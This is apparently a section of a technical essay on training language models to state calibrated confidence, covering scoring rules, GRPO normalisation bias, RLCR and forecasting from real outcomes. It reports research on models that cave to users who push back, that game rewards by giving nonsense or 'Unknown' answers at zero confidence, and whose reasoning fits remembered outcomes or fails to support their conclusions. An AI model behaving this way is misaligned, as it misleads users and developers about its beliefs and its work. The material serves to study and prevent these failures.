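The derivations assume that the forecaster tries to maximise the expected score, but people often don't. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. The analyst's pay is 100 × [1 − (q − x)²], where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report pays 93.75 for success and 43.75 for failure, an average of 81.25 given the analyst's belief. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that certainty. Competitions can also distort reports. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives an example in which a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance does best by reporting about 84%.

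Reinforcement learning is not risk-averse, but GRPO, a common training method, introduces a different distortion. GRPO samples a group of replies to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each reply's advantage by the spread of scores in the group, which causes the distortion even though it keeps the ranking of the replies the same.

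Suppose a model's sampled reports cluster tightly around an honest 0.3. Under the Brier score, a small increase in the report raises the score by 1.4 times the increase if the claim is true, and lowers it by 0.6 times the increase if the claim is false. Weighted by their chances of 30% and 70%, the gain and the loss both come to 0.42 times the increase, so training on the raw scores leaves the report where it is. But all the replies in a group share the same outcome, and the spread of their scores is proportional to 1.4 when the claim is true and to 0.6 when it is false. Dividing the scores by this spread makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. Because the claim is false more often, the report then drifts towards zero.

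*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this overconfidence in experiments with GRPO, and found that predictions were calibrated without the division by the group's standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also flatten the probabilities or move them between answers. Subtracting the group's average doesn't cause these distortions. Leaving out the division is easy, but a developer who checked only that the scoring rule was proper would miss the problem.

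### Calibration, discrimination and base uncertainty

A Brier score mixes together several qualities of a set of forecasts. Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, extend the idea to every proper rule. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. For each group, let z be that probability, f the fraction of its claims that turned out true, and w the group's share of all the claims. Let b be the base rate, the fraction true overall. Then

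average Brier score = sum of w(f − z)² − sum of w(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first sum is the calibration error. The second sum measures discrimination, which lowers the loss. The last term is the base uncertainty, which depends only on the claims.

Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 30 are true. An assistant that always answers 30% has no calibration error and no discrimination, so it scores 0.21, the base uncertainty. Brier's paper has a real example with the same base rate, in which it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.095 on the scale used here, whereas a constant 30% would have scored 0.21.

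A second assistant sorts the claims into 50 that it rates at 10%, of which 5 are true, and 50 that it rates at 50%, of which 25 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination lowers its score by 0.04, to 0.17. If approval is added with a weight of λ = 0.4, the best reports rise by 20 points, to 30% and 70%. The assistant still separates the claims as well as before, but flattery has added a calibration error of 0.04, which cancels the benefit of that separation and brings the score back to 0.21.

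Something similar happened with real forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four forecasting methods, including a world-leading system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The Centre's forecasts showed more discrimination than two of the other three, but had the worst Brier score, 0.266, because they were poorly calibrated. A constant forecast at the observed frequency of rain would have scored 0.244.

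Good calibration can also hide agreement bias. Suppose λ is 0.2 and raters reward movement towards the user's belief. The model then reports 40% both for claims it rates at 30% that users endorse and for an equal number it rates at 50% that users reject. Overall, 40% of the claims reported at 40% are true. The bias shows up only as lost discrimination, or when the developer checks calibration separately for endorsed and rejected claims. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a small experiment consistent with this, in which training a model to agree with planted wrong answers raised its calibration error on a standard test by only 0.006, which could easily be chance.

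Comparing scores across different sets of questions can also mislead. If only 5% of users' claims are true, an assistant that always answers 5% scores 0.0475, far better than the discriminating assistant's 0.17 on the harder set. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores can be compared directly only on the same questions. They add that a common correction, rescaling a score against a reference forecast, generally makes a proper rule improper.

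### What the score does not cover

Properness concerns the probability a model reports for a given question, but doesn't determine which questions the model answers. The negative Brier score is never above zero, so if a reply without a probability earns zero, leaving the probability out is the safest choice. A developer can fix this by adding 0.25 to every scored report. An honest model's expected score is then 0.25 − p(1 − p), where p is the probability it assigns to the claim, and this is never negative. But the expected score is zero for a claim at 50% and nearly 0.25 for an obvious one, so a model free to choose its claims would score best by stating obvious ones.

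A proper scoring rule also doesn't ensure that the model looks anything up. Liu and Saona point out that a rule can make honest reporting optimal and still reward research too little to justify the effort. If the model gives a claim a 30% probability, consulting a reliable source would cut its expected Brier loss from 0.21 to about zero. If training also penalises long replies or searches, and the penalty for checking is more than 0.21, the model does best to report an honest 30% and skip the search. Under the log score, checking would reduce the expected loss by about 0.61.

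The score also leaves out the rest of the reply. An assistant could state 30% and then spend four paragraphs helping the user plan as though the claim were true. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) note in *Pander Score* that the probabilities a model states on request may not match the confidence it conveys in ordinary prose. They measured the prose by having other models judge how strongly each reply supported a claim. On their measure, a score of 20 means the support in a model's replies moves about a fifth as far as the user's opinion does, in log odds.

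Claude Fable 5's deference score was close to zero in conversation, the best of the current flagship models, but it rose to 19 when users assigned it a task that took the claim for granted. All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested were more deferential when given tasks. The researchers kept only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user, so ordinary obedience does little to excuse the deference. Training on scores might still improve prose, but a developer would need to test for that, because users seldom ask for a probability when they request something like a leaflet.

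Finally, a proper rule rewards honest reporting of a belief, but the belief may be wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) illustrates this with 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. At first they were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their probability estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. In the final test, a better Brier score gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus. Two of the three groups were still as badly calibrated as before, because they didn't know how overconfident they were. Only the group that had practised alongside an unusually cautious AI improved.

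Training a model differs from paying a person because each score adjusts the network directly. Over many questions, this pushes the model's reports towards the frequency with which the resolver marks similar claims true, as far as the model can tell the claims apart. That frequency differs from how often the claims are true if the resolver makes mistakes. For example, if the resolver gets one claim in ten backwards, the best report for a claim with a 30% chance of being true is 34%. The algebra also assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome, which fails when a forecast changes what people do.

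## Training a model to state its confidence in an answer

Premise 3, the claim that developers can train models on proper scores without losing accuracy, is easiest to test on questions with known answers. The answer key is the resolver, and it settles each question within seconds. But the model chooses the answer it rates, so under the Brier score alone it could do perfectly by writing nonsense and rating it at 0%.

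### Keeping the model from choosing nonsense

*Beyond Binary Rewards* solves this by also paying for correct answers. Its method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. At 80% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. In general, if an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q, the expected reward is

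p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Honest confidence makes the last term zero and leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. Suppose the model can give an answer with a 60% chance of being right or one with a 30% chance. If it reports its confidence honestly, the first scores 0.36 on average, the second 0.09, and deliberate nonsense 0. Under the Brier score alone, the 60% answer would score −0.24 on average, which is lower than the 0 for nonsense.

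The same construction fails with the log score. An honest report then earns, on average,

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this expected reward is about −0.19, whereas an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The model would therefore get a higher expected reward by writing nonsense whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving two points for a correct answer lowers that threshold to about 31%, but no fixed number of points removes it, because the log score has no lower limit. The theorem in *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore covers only bounded rules, and only when correctness has enough weight.

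*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the RLCR reward is exactly twice the average result for a user who acts on an answer only if the model's confidence reaches some threshold t. When the user acts, they gain 1 − t if the answer is right and lose t if it is wrong, and the average is taken over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The reward therefore suits an assistant whose users differ widely in how much risk they accept, but works less well if nearly all of them need 99% certainty.

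Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, kept the log score but trained only the words that state the model's confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model first writes an answer, which becomes part of the prompt, so it can't improve its score by switching to an answer that is easier to rate. The researchers also capped the log score's penalty, which is otherwise unlimited.

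### What the training achieved

The main RLCR experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, both for another third, and neither for the rest, so the text often gave the model a reason for doubt. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

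The table compares the results with those of ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The classifier is a second model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers.

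| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Unfamiliar accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

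RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the unfamiliar datasets. Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, but a model could achieve that without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The correctness-only model was wrong 37% of the time and stated near-certainty about almost every answer, so its calibration error was also 0.37. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, against 0.37 for the correctness-only model. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer stating near-certainty about almost every answer, and a small part came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

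The results on unfamiliar datasets are better evidence that the model learned something general. Correctness-only training made calibration on these datasets worse than in the pretrained model. RLCR made it much better, but the calibration error of 0.21 is still large. The model's confidence in contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question also often added up to more than 100%.

RLCR gave a similar result when the model was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 72.7%, against 72.9% for correctness-only training, and its calibration error was 0.10, against 0.26. The classifier discriminated better than RLCR here, scoring 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR caught up when the researchers first had the model imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty, but this step lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%.

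RLCR models write such an analysis before stating a confidence. The analysis helps, but the reward matters more. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. When the model trained only for correctness was asked for an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*Rewarding Doubt* started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On the experiment's trivia questions, the original model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.35. Asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agreed, which requires no training, reduced the error to 0.11. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, found that training on the log score substantially improved calibration, including on common-sense and medical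 questions, which the model had not trained on.

Other researchers have found larger accuracy losses from RLCR. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, RLCR reduced overconfidence on a set of hard competition problems by more than half, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. On a coding benchmark, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. Training correctness and confidence through separate objectives preserved accuracy. These losses don't contradict the theorem, because it describes the model that earns the most reward, and training may stop well short of that model.

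The formula suggests one reason why performance on hard problems could suffer. At a stated confidence of q, the reward for a correct answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one. A model that states 10% confidence therefore gains only 0.2 by being right, compared with 1 under correctness-only training. This explanation is tentative because GRPO can rescale small reward differences within a group of replies.

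### Confidence that stays high

A more basic difficulty is getting the model to vary its stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, calibration error fell but discrimination did not improve. The model had shifted between a few high confidence values until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

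Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model produces. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model outputs "95%" in 99 samples out of 100 and "30%" in the other. The 30% estimate gets a much better Brier score, but a group of eight replies usually won't contain it. Wang and colleagues proved that the average push towards a number is proportional to how often the model already outputs it. In this example, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model output the two numbers equally often.

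Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 40%, so right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones a target of 20%. The targets average 40%, which preserves calibration for the question while teaching the model to state more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They balanced the examples so that every level of confidence appeared equally often, and they trained the model to imitate the reasoning of correct answers only.

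This step improved both calibration and discrimination in tests on 16 benchmarks when it was used before five different reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and a relative of *Rewarding Doubt*. Accuracy stayed about the same. This work is the strongest follow-up to RLCR because it explains a failure and repairs it across several methods.

Two other groups met the same obstacle. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an RLCR-style run on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which mean stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 steps while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned the run only lightly, so it may be weak evidence of how well the method can work. With imitation training alone, they got a calibration error of 0.031 from the same starting model. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*,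 Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured the probability a model assigns to its final choice instead of the confidence it states. In the three models they tested, at least 94% of sampled answers had a probability above 99%, so correctness-only training had almost no moderate confidence to reinforce.

Premise 3 therefore holds for small models and questions with answer keys if the reward favors correct answers and the model already produces a range of confidence levels for training to select among. Accuracy can still fall on hard problems, but a developer can probably avoid this by training confidence separately.

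### A user who pushes back

These experiments all ask the model a question and grade its answer, but none includes a user who then says, "I'm a doctor, and I'm sure it's B." As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether a model trained with RLCR or a similar reward is less likely to give in to such a user. The closest training study, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), includes users' opinions, but its main reward compares answers with other answers and gives no credit for correctness.

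The RLCR reward would favour keeping the original answer if training included users who dispute it. Suppose that, given the user's objection, the model's answer has an 80% chance of being right and the user's has a 10% chance. Keeping the answer and reporting 80% confidence earns 0.64 on average, while switching and reporting 10% earns 0.01. A model trained without such objections has had no chance to learn this. Calibration figures wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that always switches and reports 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated if the users are right 10% of the time.

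Without this training, models can be easily swayed by a confident but wrong expert. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a confident expert endorsing a wrong option. GPT-5 adopted the wrong option 4% of the time and GPT-4 80%. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same family and size as the one in the RLCR experiment, adopted it 69% of the time. Since the RLCR group has published its trained models, another researcher could run this test on them without training new ones.

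Indirect evidence suggests that a model's calibration on neutral questions doesn't hold when a user argues with it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked a version of Llama 3.1 questions from three datasets, then tried to persuade it to change its answers. The calibration error of the probabilities it assigned to its own words rose by 0.10 to 0.20. In nearly a quarter of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. *AssertBench* (2025) found that calibration error was lowest when the user agreed with a true claim or otherwise framed it positively, and highest under negative framing. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 percentage points for Anthropic's models and nearly 68 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

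Zhang and colleagues then trained a small separate network to read the model's internal activity and estimate whether its latest answer was correct. On trivia questions, this network had a calibration error of only 0.023 after the attempted persuasion, compared with 0.264 for the model's own word probabilities. The researchers had not changed the model itself, and it gave way as readily as before, so well-calibrated confidence estimates don't help a system resist pressure unless the system uses them. When the researchers used the network's estimates to influence the model's choice of words, accuracy became much more stable over the conversation.

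Asking a model to state its confidence may even make it easier to sway. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that had to rate their confidence gave in to persuasion more often in 12 of 18 model-dataset combinations. Answers that began with lower confidence were also more likely to change, as expected if the model really was less sure of them. These models had no special training in calibration, but the result suggests caution about methods that work mainly by lowering confidence, since a model that drops from 95% to 60% on a correct answer is closer to abandoning it.

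### When agreeing improves the score

The Brier score could also mislead a developer who relied on it to detect agreement bias. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024), models predicted how unfinished conversations would end, sometimes after a user had suggested an answer. When every suggestion was wrong, the models' accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points, but the Brier scores of their confidence estimates improved by 7 to 10 percentage points. On factual questions, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less, and the one Brier score reported for that case barely changed.

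Base uncertainty accounts for much of this paradox. If a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, its Brier score is 0.24. If wrong suggestions lower its accuracy to 15% and it always reports 15%, the score improves to about 0.13. The model is then far less useful, but its failures are easier to predict. Sicilia and colleagues refitted their confidence estimates for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, so the estimates could adjust to the lower accuracy. On a rescaled score that corrects for average accuracy, the standard estimates barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones in the conversation task.

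A model's calibration may be separate from its resistance to endorsing wrong answers. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, penalised it for contradicting them and added a bonus for confident language. After 750 training steps, the model's calibration error on 1,000 ordinary exam questions had not risen significantly, and its accuracy had hardly changed.

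This small null result from one model fits the idea of two traits but is weak support for it, and it can't exclude a modest link. The exam questions contained no user opinion, so they tested only whether the damage spread to neutral questions. At first, Qwen3-8B also corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and the training may not have made it very agreeable.

### Training resistance directly

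In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) made resistance to pressure a separate goal. For each of 800 topics, they wrote two sets of evidence supporting opposite positions and recorded the model's answer to each. They then added an authoritative-sounding assertion of one position, at three levels of forcefulness. A resistant model should follow the evidence and ignore the assertion.

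Their GRPO reward had five parts. Four rewarded the model for staying close to its unpressured answer, agreeing with the evidence, changing position when the evidence contradicted the user, and, in mathematics and physics, being factually correct. The fifth penalised vague or automatic agreement. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 with one part removed at a time. Without the reward for staying close to the unpressured answer, their measure of movement under pressure rose from 0.031 to 0.155, while faithfulness to the evidence barely changed. Removing the correctness reward raised movement only to 0.040.

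The experiment is a poor guide to what RLCR's correctness point would do, because its correctness reward compared the reply with the model's own unpressured answer, not with an answer key. This weakens the apparent finding that resistance needs its own reward and that rewarding correctness does little to produce it. The original Llama model had also scored 0.030 for movement on factual questions, slightly better than the fully trained one. Initial imitation training had worsened this score to 0.143, and the resistance reward seems mostly to have repaired that damage. The gains on opinion questions were more genuine, with movement falling from 0.068 to 0.031.

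The trained models improved on a test they had not trained for. When a user mentioned a wrong answer in passing, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by about 16 percentage points in each of five models, although it was still 55% for Llama 3.1. Excessive validation of users also declined, but acceptance of their doubtful premises did not, which again suggests that sycophancy consists of several distinct behaviors. The study did not measure confidence, so it does not show whether less sycophantic models are better or worse calibrated.

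*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) criticises this type of reward for not teaching a model how reliable a source is. Mohsin and colleagues define a doctor's unsupported opinion as pressure, to which the ideal model gives no weight. But a doctor's opinion on a medical question usually deserves some weight, and a proper score would reward the model for learning how much if its training prompts included such opinions.

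Calibration and resistance to pressure are best treated as two traits that one reward could train together. Calibration depends on the questions, and a model calibrated on neutral ones may be badly calibrated on the same questions after a user objects. Even if the calibration test includes objections, a model can abandon a good answer and stay calibrated by reporting accurate doubts about its replacement. The reward therefore also has to give the better answer a higher score, as RLCR does, or fix the claim in advance, as *Rewarding Doubt* does. Applying the second approach to the user's own claim leaves the model no other answer to switch to, and moving too far towards the user becomes an error in the stated probability.

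## Training a model on how real events turned out

The questions in those experiments already had answers when the model was given them. Users often bring an assistant claims about things that haven't happened yet, such as that a bill will pass or a rival will cut its prices. A developer can still train on these claims by waiting for the outcome, or by using events that happened after the model's training data ends. This is a harder test of premise 3 because the score then depends partly on chance, and a foolish forecast can score better than a sensible one.

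### From a news story to a reward

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues turned about 248,000 newspaper articles into 52,000 training questions. One language model read each article and wrote three questions about it. One sample question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Each question came with background, a rule for settling it and the article's answer (here, Yulia Svyrydenko). Another model removed questions that the article didn't clearly settle, kept the best one per article and rewrote any that gave away the answer. Only 7% of the questions remained, and the training set cost about $2,200 to make.

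During training, the model sees the question and up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the question resolved. It writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and a probability. GRPO updates the model using several sampled forecasts for each question.

For a yes/no question, the reward is the negative Brier score. Suppose the model forecasts 20%, 50% and 80% in three samples, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.25 and −0.04, which average −0.31. Training makes the 80% reply much more likely, the 50% reply slightly more likely and the 20% reply less likely. If the event hadn't happened, training would have made the 20% reply much more likely and the 80% reply less likely.

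A small language model grades answers to open-ended questions by comparing the forecaster's answer with the article's. Chandak and colleagues checked its grading by hand and agreed with it more than 95% of the time.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had earlier used 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they gave a model with 14 billion parameters the news headlines up to a random date while the market was open. In a larger run, they added 100,000 questions generated from sources such as news articles. On 1,265 later questions, the Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven forecasts per question, and calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger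 model, scored 0.202, but Polymarket's prices beat every model.

The method also works on larger models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model and reported a 27% better Brier score and half the calibration error on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes similar training of a 120-billion-parameter model for a forecasting system built by the company Mantic.

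*AlphaBet* trained a model with 106 billion parameters to search for its own evidence. Accuracy on new questions rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Assigning equal probability to every outcome would have scored 0.771.

The researchers then separated finding evidence from judging it. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. The trained model's articles improved those models' Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It was still 0.035 better with no articles, so part of the gain came from better default probabilities.

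In these experiments, accuracy and calibration mostly improved together. This is easier to achieve with yes/no questions than in the RLCR experiments, because the model doesn't choose the claim it rates.

### Why the Brier reward produced "Unknown"

With open-ended questions the model again chooses its own answer, and Chandak and colleagues ran into a form of the nonsense problem. Of the three rewards they compared, accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by stating 0% confidence every time. The reward they call the Brier score is the RLCR formula, which includes one point for a correct answer. A model trained on it answered "Unknown", with confidence near zero, in about 40% of samples.

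An honest answer earns p² on average, where p is its chance of being right. A best guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" earns 0. The guess is still the better choice, as the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* requires, but the difference is so small that training hardly favours it.

Chandak and colleagues added a second point for a correct answer, which raises the average reward to p + p². The 5% guess now gets an average reward of 0.0525, about twenty times as much as before. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved while the Brier measure got no worse.

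Whether that improves an assistant depends on the user. A researcher looking for leads may want the 5% guess, while someone about to act on the answer may be better off hearing "I don't know".

### How noisy a single outcome is

In mathematics, a right answer always scores better than a wrong one, but a correct forecast can score worse than an incorrect one on a single question. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and compare forecasts of 70% and 60%. The 70% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. The correct forecast loses on 30% of such questions, and its average advantage is only 0.01. It would take about 340 questions for that advantage to exceed twice its standard error.

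Levy tested how much this noise matters, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for getting close to the answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a probability, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of resolving as "yes", and scored the model only against the result of that random draw. After 512 examples, the model trained on real answers got about 75% of problems right, and the one trained on random draws got about 65%. A model rewarded only for correct formatting got about 67%, so the model trained on random draws had learned nothing useful from them.

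Levy also trained models on real events that had already resolved, letting them look things up in old versions of Wikipedia. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. But Levy had kept the step in GRPO that divides by the spread of scores, and added a note in October 2026 saying that this weakens the results based on outcomes. The experiments are better evidence that small, badly configured runs fail than that outcomes are too noisy to learn from.

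Noise can still disrupt training in a narrow domain with plenty of data. Singh, Reddy and colleagues' *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding the models based on game results failed, but they matched the betting market's calibration after the researchers removed the noise from the training labels.

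The simplest remedy is to train on more questions. Chandak and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters kept improving as they enlarged its training set. A developer can also ask about the same event on several dates, as *AlphaBet* did with 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. Training on several dates per event gave a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 for one date (lower is better). The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but only 0.017 within three days of the outcome. The extra dates don't provide independent outcomes, but they show the model the same event when less evidence was available.

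Levy's own remedy was to replace the outcome with the current price on Polymarket. If the market price is 70%, a forecast of 70% always scores better than one of 60%. After training on 512 busy markets, even Levy's smallest model matched market prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A price is still an opinion, but it comes from bettors, who have no reason to flatter an assistant's user and who lose money when they are wrong. That makes it a better target than a rater's approval. However, a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes, and most questions that users ask have no market.

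### Forecasts that drift to 0% and 100%

GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which pushes probabilities away from their honest values. When Turtel and colleagues trained with standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model trained with standard GRPO described the chance as "almost zero" in its reasoning and then answered 0.000.

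*Uncalibrated Reasoning* tested the same effect where the true probabilities were known. The experiment used 20 categories of question, each with its own chance of a "yes", and allowed forecasts from 1% to 99%. Standard GRPO drove the forecast to 1% in every category where the chance was below half and to 99% in every category where it was above half. The calibration error was 0.24 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division.

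They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

*AlphaBet* derives the target that standard GRPO moves towards when a question has several possible outcomes. Let p(k) be the honest probability of outcome k, and let s(k) be the spread of the sampled forecasts' scores if k happens. With large groups, training pushes the forecast for k towards a value proportional to

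p(k) / (s(k) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the honest probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the spreads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Ignoring ε, the target becomes 67%, 20% and 13%. The spreads change as the model learns, so the target keeps moving.

In the paper's controlled runs, the division made both Brier and log scores worse, whichever served as the reward, and left accuracy about the same. The remedy is to leave it out, as Chandak and colleagues also did.

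Training with the log score can also teach a model false certainty. To avoid infinite penalties, *AlphaBet* treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. A model that estimates an event's chance at 0.05% then does best by reporting 0%, because doing so doesn't increase its penalty if the event happens. This rarely matters for elections, but it could matter for a rare and fatal side effect. The Brier score avoids this problem because it doesn't need a floor.

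### When the answer leaks into the question

A model can appear to forecast well because it already has the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues, distinguishes answers that leak through the information supplied with a question from those that leak through the model's training data.

When a model writes questions from articles about what happened, the information supplied with them often leaks the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting. Training on the same number with the leaks removed made it better, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better still. Leaky questions probably teach a model to look for hints in the prompt, which would be a bad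 habit in an assistant when the hint is a user's mistaken belief.

The way questions are selected can also leak information. "Will the minister resign before June?" can resolve early only if the minister resigns, so a set of questions that have already resolved by March will contain too many resignations. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also had OpenAI's o3 look for news stories containing information from after the forecast date, and dropped the affected questions.

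Most past events can't be used as questions because the model's training data leaks their outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using events that the model remembers poorly, or inventing events. The outcomes of invented events would also have to be invented, however, so the reward would no longer depend on how real events turned out.

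*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both kinds of leak by asking about the next day's events. Each day, the system gathers about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps around 500, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will be 84–85°F. At 20:00, the model must search the web at least once and give a probability. The system stores the whole attempt, looks up the outcome at 20:30 the next day, calculates the reward and updates the model. Three open models improved in accuracy, probability scores and calibration over successive rounds.

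An outcome can't leak before it happens, but the daily cycle favours questions that resolve overnight. Questions that take a long time to resolve need other methods.

### Reasoning that gets credit for luck

Reinforcement learning rewards the whole reply, including the reasoning. If the 80% forecast is rewarded because the event happened, training also reinforces the argument behind it, even if that argument was bad. Bad arguments should score worse over many questions, but on any single yes/no question they have a good chance of reaching the right answer. Lee and colleagues call this the simple reward structure problem. Chandak and colleagues chose open-ended questions partly because a bad argument seldom leads to the right answer on them.

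Training a model on the same questions more than once can make its forecasts worse. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once because on later passes it "learns the future", meaning it can recall the result and write an argument to fit. The danger seems to depend on the setup, since Chandak and colleagues made five passes through their questions and still got better forecasts on new events. In Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published training recipe with 1,024 questions, most of the improvement comes in the first of two passes.

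Reading an agent's reasoning is not a reliable way to check its answer. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent can write a coherent argument and then reach a conclusion the argument doesn't support. This is harder to spot in a forecast, because no one knows the right answer yet.

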